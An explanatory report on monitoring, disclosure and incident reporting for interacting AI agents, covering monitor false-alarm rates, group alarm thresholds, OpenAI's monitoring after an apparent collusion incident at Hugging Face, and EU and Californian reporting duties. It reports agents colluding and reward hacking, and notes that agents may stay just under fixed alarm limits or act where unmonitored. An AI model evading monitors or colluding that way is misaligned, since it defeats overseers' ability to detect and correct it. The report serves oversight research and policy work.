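When most interactions between agents are legitimate, even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose agents have a million interactions, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, staff will spend about 834 hours finding the nine harmful interactions.

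In general, if h is the share of interactions that are harmful, d the share of harmful ones that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Because harmful interactions are so rare, the false alarm rate matters most. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless interactions. Staff could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more harmful interactions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off, since false alarms wear down users' trust and missed cases allow harm.

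A second monitor can check what the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about eight true alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for a small team to handle. But two monitors built on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes. Monitors that follow fixed rules are more predictable, though they tend to miss new kinds of failure.

Counting alarms by group can help more than adding monitors. Suppose the million interactions come from 10,000 groups of agents, with 100 interactions in each, and all ten harmful interactions happen in one group. The original monitor raises about one false alarm in a harmless group but about ten alarms in the harmful one. If staff investigate only groups with eight or more alarms, they will find the harmful group about 97 per cent of the time and investigate a harmless group about once in every 12 million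 interactions.

This result depends on false alarms being scattered at random. In practice, a team of agents doing legitimate security work might set off dozens at once. The method also fails if the ten harmful interactions are spread over ten groups, because each group then has only about two alarms. Staff also have to know which agents belong together, and identifiers and records of contact help with this. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just under any fixed limit, so staff would need to change the limit of eight from time to time or combine it with other signals.

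This problem mostly disappears when agents should have no contact at all, as in OpenAI's test, because staff can treat every message as a violation and expect few false alarms. Developers and platforms can create more settings like this by blocking contacts that agents do not need and watching for attempts to make them.

### Private messages and trade secrets

Anyone who reads agents' messages also learns about the private affairs of the people and companies they act for. A shopper's agent may mention an illness or a debt, and a company's agent may reveal the lowest price it will accept. An observer can reduce the intrusion by recording only the sender, recipient, time and size of each message. These records are enough to map contacts and spot sudden changes in volume, but not to tell a malicious instruction from an invoice. They can still reveal sensitive information. If a firm's agents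 suddenly start contacting insolvency lawyers, for example, an observer can guess that the firm is in financial trouble.

Developers also keep some information confidential. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A competitor is unlikely to get as much access as the investigators had. Hammond and colleagues point out that methods for measuring group behaviour may require information about deployed agents that is unavailable to outsiders and to other developers who want to know how their own agents affect the group.

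Cryptography partly solves this problem, because it lets companies calculate a joint figure without showing each other their data. Suppose three companies have counted 12, 7 and 30 suspicious contacts. The first splits its 12 into three random numbers that add up to 12, such as 50, −61 and 23. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other companies, which do the same with their own counts. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the result. The published results add up to 49, the correct total, but no company has revealed its count. Two companies that shared their counts with each other could work out the third's, so the method protects each count better when many companies take part.

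A total like this could show that suspicious contacts are rising across an industry, but not which agents are responsible, and a company could enter a false count. Hammond and colleagues suggest other tools, such as cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. These would make it harder to lie about which agent is running, but a company could still leave interactions out of its records. The Gradient Institute researchers say that methods for combining monitoring data from several organisations are at an early stage.

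### Who is watching now

Since the intrusion, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models and to its internal programming agents. It aims to cover all internal use of models with tools. It wants staff to hear of a concern within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule can work only if serious alerts are rare, because thousands of false ones would halt research or lead staff to ignore them.

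Most of these measures cover one agent or one run at a time. The plan's clearest step towards monitoring groups is a set of triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. OpenAI was still developing these triggers in August. OpenAI also recommends that customers use a setting in its programming tool Codex that has a second model review risky actions before the agent carries them out. This can stop a dangerous action but does not show what many customers' agents are doing together.

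Outsiders have few figures for judging this monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, although it cites an OpenAI statement that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic goes unmonitored. Even that could be a lot, since 0.1 per cent of a billion actions is a million, and the gap matters more if agents can choose to act where they are not monitored. The paper suggests that outside evaluators test whether they can. It also reports that Anthropic tested its training monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and that the monitoring reliably caught about 90 per cent of them. The test did not measure how well the monitoring detects unfamiliar tricks or groups of agents.

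METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues could examine the collaboration in July, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the fixes would work.

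No public body appears to be continuously monitoring deployed agents across companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many techniques for tracking AI systems and their effects, but it also describes large gaps in putting them into practice and warns that people who want to avoid detection can get around most of the techniques. A public body would also need companies to supply data, voluntarily or by law. It could start by asking for counts of messages and unexpected contacts between agents, which would reveal much less than the messages themselves.

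## Disclosure of how systems depend on and interact with one another

Hammond and colleagues want developers to record in advance which systems share a model, a tool or a dataset, and they point to two existing proposals, ecosystem graphs and reward reports. Monitoring can show that hundreds of agents failed in the same hour, but only after the harm has begun.

### What a card about one model leaves out

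Suppose a hotel uses three agents from three companies. One books rooms, one pays suppliers and one answers guests' questions. Each company honestly reports that its agent fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three agents fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if all three run on the same model and the model causes every failure, they fail together on one day in 100. Even if the model causes only half of each agent's failures, they fail together on about one day in 200.

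Each agent's own failure rate is 1 per cent in all of these cases, so the hotel could not tell the cases apart by reading three separate documents. The model's system card would not help either, because it covers tests of the model, not the products other companies later build on it.

Shared components can also hurt the same person repeatedly. If ten employers screen applications with products built on one model, and the model misreads an applicant's CV, she may lose her chance at all ten jobs. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of problem outcome homogenisation.

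A card about one model also leaves out what two models can do together. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and others in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced software with security holes in 43 per cent of cases when working together, but in under 3 per cent when each worked alone. Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft and wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

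### Ecosystem graphs

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023) proposes a public map of what AI products are made from. The assets on the map are datasets, models and applications, and an arrow runs to each asset from every other asset needed to build it. Each asset also has a card with details such as who made it, who may use it, how users can report problems and how it is known to fail.

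By 16 March 2023, the researchers had mapped 262 assets from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. The map showed hubs, or assets that many others rely on. One was The Pile, a collection of text that at least five organisations had used to train their models. A regulator with limited staff could check the hubs first.

The table sketches a graph for the hotel's three agents. All the names and faults are invented.

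| Asset | Type | Maker | Built on | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text collection | Dataset | Company A | None found | Few texts about small currencies |
| Alder | Model | Company A | Web text collection | Sometimes swaps day and month |
| Exchange-rate service | Application | Company B | Unknown | Old rates at weekends |
| Booking agent | Application | Company C | Alder, exchange-rate service | Occasional double bookings |
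| Payment agent | Application | Company D | Alder, exchange-rate service | Pays some invoices twice |
| Guest-service agent | Application | Company E | Alder, booking agent | Quotes out-of-date menus |

"None found" means someone looked for the information without success, while "unknown" means the information must exist but is not public. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction so that readers can tell whether a practice is secret or doesn't exist.

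A reader of the graph can follow the arrows in either direction. If Company A releases a faulty update to Alder, the graph shows that all three agents are at risk. If the exchange-rate service fails, the booking and payment agents will make mistakes, and the guest-service agent may quote wrong prices because it relies on the booking agent. Company E may never have heard of Company B. In the other direction, if customers of several products complain about wrong totals, an investigator can look for a component that all the products share.

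Bommasani and colleagues compare this with car recalls. When a batch of brakes is faulty, American rules require a recall of the cars that contain them, and the US road safety agency has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. In 2023, the researchers doubted that anyone would reliably warn the makers and users of AI products if, for example, an attacker had poisoned a popular dataset, and no comparable agency was responsible for doing so.

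The graph records what a developer needs to build a product, so it has no arrow between finished agents that interact only in use. This limitation matters for multi-agent risk. If the hotel's payment agent negotiates with a laundry's sales agent, neither appears on the other's card. The arrows also don't show whether a product has a backup model or stops working if its only model becomes unavailable.

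### Reward reports

A system that keeps learning can stop behaving as its developer documented. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for these systems that the developer keeps updating. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a high reward, a number its designers define. A pricing program's reward might be its profit.

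A reward report has six sections: basic details, what the designers want the system to optimise, whom it affects and how they can object, how it works, how the designers tested it, and how they will maintain it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card after every update would not be an adequate substitute, because a model card does not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong.

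They also want designers to consider how the world changes in response to a system, which they call exogenous feedback. In Los Gatos, California, for example, routing programs contributed to congestion on suburban roads by recommending a shortcut that could not handle so many drivers. This feedback can also come from other agents, which may change their behaviour when a new agent arrives.

The maintenance section is the most useful for multi-agent risk. It states how often the designers will review the report and which events will trigger an earlier review, and it logs changes with the reasons for them. For example, the owner of a petrol station whose software learns from its rivals' prices could promise a review if margins rise by more than 10 per cent without an obvious cause. In Germany, the rise in margins where two stations competed would have triggered that review. The log would record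 when the software had last changed and what the staff did next.

But a station owner who profits from higher margins has little reason to investigate them. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a defined group could also have the power to trigger an audit by requesting one. Customers or a competition authority could have this role.

The researchers wrote an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. The report includes questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline. Meta's designers helped the researchers interpret the available documents. The example shows that outsiders can write such a report with a developer's help, but it does not show that the report prevented any harm.

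Many agents change without retraining, because they save notes from one task and use them in the next. Nugteren points out that this fits badly with EU law, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" and treats modifications as separate events. An agent that learns a little from every negotiation may never have a single change large enough to count as substantial.

### A draft interaction disclosure

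Neither document is designed to cover how finished agents interact once deployed. The table below sketches an interaction disclosure that would cover this. It combines several proposals and is not an existing standard. The entry on shared dependencies comes from ecosystem graphs. Much of the rest follows Nugteren, who recommends that the European Commission require providers to document how their agents behave under competitive and cooperative pressure, which protocols they use, the limits on their actions, and whether multi-agent tests are missing. The examples describe the hotel's fictional payment agent.

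| Entry | What the developer would disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partner agents tested | Partners and versions, situations, results, and what it did not test | Two released sales agents and one hostile agent, 500 runs each; overpaid the hostile agent in four runs; no tests with groups of three or more |
| Protocols supported | How the agent connects to tools and other agents, and how it checks who they are | Model Context Protocol for tools; rejects messages from agents without a credential |
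| Shared dependencies | Models, tools and services, with versions and backups | Alder 2.1 and one exchange-rate service; no backup for either |
| Known failures | Faults involving other systems, and whether the developer has fixed them | Paid twice when two agents sent the same invoice; fixed |
| Limits on delegation | Which tasks the agent may pass on, to whom and with how much authority | May ask another agent to convert a price; may not let it make payments |

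Each entry needs a date. A change log like the one in a reward report would show whether a test result still applies. If Company D replaces Alder 2.1 with a newer version, its earlier tests with the two sales agents apply to a product it no longer sells.

No single company could fill in the whole table. Nugteren would divide the work by what each company can observe. Company A would report how Alder behaves with other models and say which interactions it has not tested. Company D, which turned the model into a product, and the hotel, which knows the other agents in the building, would test the agent in its actual setting.

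With such disclosures, the hotel could see before buying that all three agents depend on Alder and that at least one has no backup. It could then choose a guest-service agent built on another model, or keep enough staff to take bookings by hand.

### What agent developers publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) measured how much developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. Searches with AI research tools produced 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be available to the public, work without programming, handle many kinds of task and act with some independence. It also had to attract many online searches or have a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several recognised groups. The final list has 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT Agent), five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

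The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in total, in public documents, websites and demonstrations. Seven of them coded the answers, each covering certain topics across all 30 agents, which helps keep the standard consistent across companies. At least one other person reviewed every answer, and coders and reviewers disagreed about only 37. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

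They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17 per cent. For safety entries, the figure was 135 of 240, or 56 per cent. That share was highest for the business platforms, at 66 per cent, and lowest for the chat products, at 44 per cent.

The index does not follow the draft disclosure, but its counts suggest which entries developers could fill in most easily.

Developers are fairly open about protocols. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol. Six, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents.

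The index also shows that almost all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Mostly, only the companies that train frontier models and some Chinese developers use their own. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety in one family could affect many products at once. They add that this concentration may make evaluation easier, since testers can focus on a handful of models. Knowing which model families a product uses is not always enough to predict a shared failure, because nine agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers, and two hotels with the same product may therefore depend on different companies.

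The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and only four agents had a system card about the agent itself and not just its underlying model. Tests with other agents are probably even rarer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do, and names Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 as an exception.

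Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight agents. Security researchers or affected parties had already made these public, so the count does not measure how open developers are. The closest evidence on limits to delegation is about when agents need permission from people. Four agents, for example, ask the user to approve only high-risk steps such as payments, but this does not show what they may hand over to another agent.

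Where an entry is missing, the company may have run the test but kept the results private. The index describes the market on 31 December 2025 and leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin and may have missed some in other languages.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety. The two editions chose agents by different rules, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved.

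### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to consider how AI systems interact. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the rules for new models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

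Nugteren notes that the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate, and that its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents". Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the 2025 report, helped lead one of the groups that drafted the code, so the researchers who made the recommendations may have influenced this wording.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names the risks but leaves much to developers' judgment, asking for an "appropriate" number of risk scenarios with an appropriate level of detail. Its safety chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them, although developers should consider other software that may foreseeably contain the model. A company could therefore test its model for a tendency to collude and report the result without ever running the model with a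 competitor's agent.

Signatories to the code must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. This helps the regulator compare companies, but it does not help a buyer such as the hotel find out which products share a model.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Nugteren notes that these rules require providers to analyse how their systems interact with others, but give companies no way to combine their findings. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that would treat linked components serving one high-risk purpose as a single system, so that a company could not avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts. The guidelines would not cover independent companies' agents that cause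 harm together when no single product has a high-risk purpose.

Other draft guidelines from the same month would require an agent to disclose that it is an AI system wherever it is likely to interact with a person. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents in the index do this by default. The guidelines would not require a company to tell the person that several agents had shaped the answer.

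California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they need not hire any. The law does not mention collusion or miscoordination. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

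The law could therefore cover a cyberattack by a group of agents if one developer's model played a large part in it. It probably wouldn't cover a chain of small errors by many companies' models, or sellers' agents that overcharge millions of customers by a few cents each. Developers may choose to include such risks in their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, probably leaves them a similar choice.

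### Secrets, attackers and unread documents

A product's list of dependencies can reveal how it works and which supplier the company could not do without. Developers already withhold such facts. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, citing competition and safety. A regulator could receive the full list in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of payment products that rely on one model. The totals would warn the public about concentration but would not help the hotel compare three products. Companies could give serious buyers the missing details under a confidentiality agreement.

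An attacker could use the same information to choose a target. If a public graph shows that 400 products rely on one small exchange-rate service, attackers have more reason to break into that service. Keeping the graph secret protects the service only partly, since attackers can often guess which models and tools are popular. A developer could publish the names of its main suppliers but report an unfixed fault only to the companies it affects.

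The documents may go unread or be too outdated to be useful. Bommasani and colleagues wrote 3,850 entries for their 262 assets, about 15 each. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 150,000 models, which would need over two million entries at that rate. In a single week of March 2023, companies announced more than a dozen products that depended on GPT-4. The researchers propose that each major developer appoint someone to maintain its part of the graph, and they raise the possibility of requiring maintenance by law.

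A shorter document in a standard format would be more likely to be used. Software could compare the disclosures for a hotel's agents and warn the manager that all three rely on Alder. An insurer could do the same for thousands of customers and charge more when one outage might lead all of them to claim at once. Both comparisons would require every company to use the same name for each version of a model.

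Developers may also not know which products depend on their models. Company A cannot list every product built on Alder, because some customers resell access to others. The ecosystem graph therefore relies on product makers to report what they used, rather than on model makers to report who used their models. Company E then has to name only Alder and the booking agent, and a central register can trace the longer chain to the exchange-rate service unless a company along the chain refuses to report.

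Agents that choose their own tools are harder to document. If the payment agent searches for a new exchange-rate service whenever the usual one is slow, Company D cannot say in advance which services the agent will depend on. The company can disclose which kinds of service the agent may choose and log the ones it uses.

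## Reporting incidents that several systems caused together

Tests and disclosure documents will miss some failures, and other companies can learn from these only if someone reports them. Most reporting rules make the company behind a single AI system responsible for reporting. These rules are harder to apply when several companies' systems caused a harm by reacting to one another. The European Union's AI Act has one of the most detailed reporting duties, and critics have examined how it would handle such cases.

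### Who must report under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether products follow EU rules.

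An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline depends on the type of harm.

| Incident | Latest time to report after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days |
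| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must then investigate and correct the fault, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident.

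Article 26 separately requires a deployer, meaning a company that only uses the system, to inform the provider first, and then the seller and the authority.

### What the critics want to change

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), dated 26 September, presented draft guidance with a reporting form and invited comments until 7 November.

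Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. They also say it gives outsiders no organised way to report. They ask the Commission to make four changes:

- Recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between AI systems as well as from one system acting alone.
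- Cover cumulative and systemic harm, including harm that is not physical and that builds up over many events.
- Recognise that interacting systems can damage collective interests such as democracy, for example by spreading false information.
- Let users, academics and civil society groups report incidents, and give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The Act is broader than the draft guidelines that Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe. It covers incidents to which a system contributes indirectly, and a provider must report even when a causal link is only reasonably likely. The researchers also call the guidelines legally binding, but Article 73 provides only for guidance to help companies comply. Better guidance could therefore make clear that interactions between systems count, but it could not extend the law to new kinds of harm.

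Anyone can already complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches. But several systems may cause harm together without any company breaking a rule. In that case there is no breach to complain about, so the request for a separate reporting route is reasonable.

The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by October, so it is not publicly known whether it will accept any of the four requests.

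### How economists studied the petrol stations

Fernández Ashman and colleagues use the German petrol stations as an example of harm that no single party caused. Hammond and colleagues took their figures for the rise in the stations' margins from a 2020 draft of the study. Assad, Clark and colleagues published the final version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, in 2024. Two of the four economists had summarised its methods and results in an earlier article.

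The economists Clark and Ershov (2023) did not know which petrol stations had bought pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how closely its prices followed the cost of crude oil, and how closely they followed the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

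Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software for reasons that also affect its margins. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each of its stations would. A brand's head office may help pay for new technology, and its decision depends less on conditions at any one station. But if a brand also changed its general pricing strategy when it introduced the software, the software's estimated effect could include the effect of the new strategy.

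| Stations compared | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | Rise of about 15 per cent |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some of which adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted | Rise of almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none adopted |

If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if its competitor will immediately match the cut. These results are good evidence that the software weakened competition, although Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or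 petrol brand broke the law.

### Which company would have had to report?

Suppose two stations in a town, each with a margin of 8 cents a litre, buy software from different suppliers. If their margins then rise by 40 per cent, a driver pays 3.2 cents more per litre, or €1.60 more for 50 litres. If each station sells three million litres a year, drivers pay an extra €192,000 a year in total.

The software suppliers are the providers, and the stations are deployers. Probably none of them would have to report under Article 73, because the duty covers only high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on these systems, lists areas such as hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, but not petrol pricing. The rules for infrastructure cover safety components, not software that sets retail prices.

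Even if the software were high-risk, higher prices would not clearly amount to a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. A regulator could perhaps call the overcharging serious harm to property, but the amount looks trivial for each driver and large only when added up across many.

Establishing cause would also be difficult. The study found no rise in margins when only some of the stations in a small market adopted the software, so each supplier could truthfully tell the authority that its product alone would not have raised them. A supplier might not know that a nearby station used the other's product. If the stations shared a supplier, that company would have the data to notice the rise but little reason to report it.

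The 15 days start when the provider learns of the incident. In this case, economists needed years of price data and statistical work to find the effect, so it is hard to say what day a supplier would have known about it.

The changes that Fernández Ashman and colleagues request would not have required anyone to report this case. To require a report, lawmakers would have to expand the list of high-risk uses or create a reporting duty that does not depend on that list. Of the requests, a way for outsiders to report incidents fits this case best, because outsiders found the pattern.

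### The 2026 postponement

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, as the critics expected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its original date.

In practice, the duty probably applies to almost nothing yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also postponed.

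Older systems may be exempt from incident reporting for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a hiring system sold before December 2027 only if its provider substantially modifies it later. A company that launches such a system a month before the deadline may therefore never have to report incidents involving that version. If a public authority uses it, however, the company must comply by August 2030.

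The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that made both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms. Two companies involved in one incident may therefore report to different bodies. The Commission should eventually have both reports, because national authorities must notify it of serious incidents, but someone there has to realise that they describe the same event.

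### Duties on the developers of large models

Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. It also suggests that developers look for incidents in news reports and research, and make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report them.

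This duty fits one of the critics' other examples better than Article 73 does. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude for a cyberattack by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidance would not clearly cover an attack whose harm built up over many tasks. Rewriting the guidance would be unlikely to bring this case under Article 73, because the article covers high-risk systems and a general programming tool is not normally one.

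Even when an incident is well documented, it can be unclear whether the law requires a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, while the Act mainly regulates models on the market.

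California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also place the duty on the developers of large models.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights rules |
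| EU, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Similar harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely |
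| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Broadly similar to California |

California's emergency office must accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, which is part of what the critics want in Europe. California also exempts the reports from public records requests, which may make developers more willing to include detail. But it covers a much narrower range of incidents than Article 73, and a slow rise in petrol prices would not qualify under either law.

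None of the four rules requires companies to file a joint report. If two developers' agents cause an incident together, each developer has to decide separately whether its own model or system meets the test.

### When no company sees the whole event

Suppose one company's AI system disconnects factories when an electricity grid is short of power, and another company's system charges home batteries when the grid has power to spare. During a small shortage, the first system disconnects some factories. This leaves spare power, so the second system starts charging thousands of batteries, which causes a larger shortage. The cycle repeats until the grid fails. This example is hypothetical, but both systems could well count as high-risk, unlike those that set petrol prices.

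Each company's logs show its own system working as intended, so each might conclude that the other was to blame and that it has nothing to report. A better rule would require any provider whose system was acting on the grid in the hour before the failure to send its logs, whether or not it believed its system was a cause. Article 73 already allows incomplete first reports, so providers could use the reporting form to list times, actions and the IDs of other systems involved, and the authority could work out the full explanation.

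This is harder than checking one company's account. The authority needs staff who can combine logs in different formats, and companies would have to keep accurate clocks, since a difference of a few seconds could reverse the apparent order of events.

### Duplicate and missing reports

If five companies are involved and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of reporting, the authority would receive three reports on average, and the chance that it receives none is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If each company's chance falls to 10 per cent because it assumes that another will report, the chance of no report rises to about 59 per cent.

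Duplicate reports are the smaller problem, because companies may describe different parts of the incident and an authority can link their reports with a shared incident number. The first company to report could also name the others involved, which would then have to add what they know. A company might name a competitor unfairly, but the competitor's logs should help show whether its system took part.

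Other EU laws make gaps in reporting more likely. Some providers, such as medical device makers, already have equivalent reporting duties under those laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights rules. Their other incident reports go to a different authority. Unless the two authorities share reports, neither may learn that a medical device and a hospital's scheduling agent failed together.

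### How much small harm is serious?

According to DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised the definition of a serious incident for leaving many terms vague or undefined. Cumulative harm makes this problem worse, because whether an incident counts as serious depends on which harms a regulator adds together. In the petrol example, the harm is €1.60 for each full tank, €192,000 a year for a town and €192 million a year for a thousand such towns.

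Lawmakers could set a reporting threshold for total losses over a fixed period, such as €10 million in a year across all affected customers. A supplier would still struggle to apply it, because calculating the loss requires estimating what prices would have been without the software. A low threshold would also produce many reports about ordinary price rises.

Public bodies are better placed than companies to look for this kind of harm. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol stations' pricing software, which would show where all the local competitors use such software and whether they use the same product. The authorities could then compare margins in those places with margins elsewhere. Companies would only have to state which software they use, not judge whether they had harmed anyone.

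### Fear of punishment and the aviation model

A company that reports under Article 73 gives evidence to an authority that can order it to change or withdraw its product. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers to inspect premises and fine the companies that report to it. Failing to report can also lead to a fine, so companies have a reason to report obvious incidents. But they may write as little as possible and decide that doubtful cases do not qualify, and incidents involving several companies will often be doubtful.

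Aviation has a partial remedy. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral host in 1976. In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers and others give their names so that staff can call them with questions. NASA removes identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes.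 A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the FAA may still record the violation if it finds out another way.

This arrangement suits events that several people saw from different positions. Two pilots and a controller may each describe the same near miss, and NASA can put their accounts together. Engineers at two AI companies could likewise each report an incident between their agents. A confidential system works better here than a fully anonymous one, because staff need to ask the reporters follow-up questions to match their accounts.

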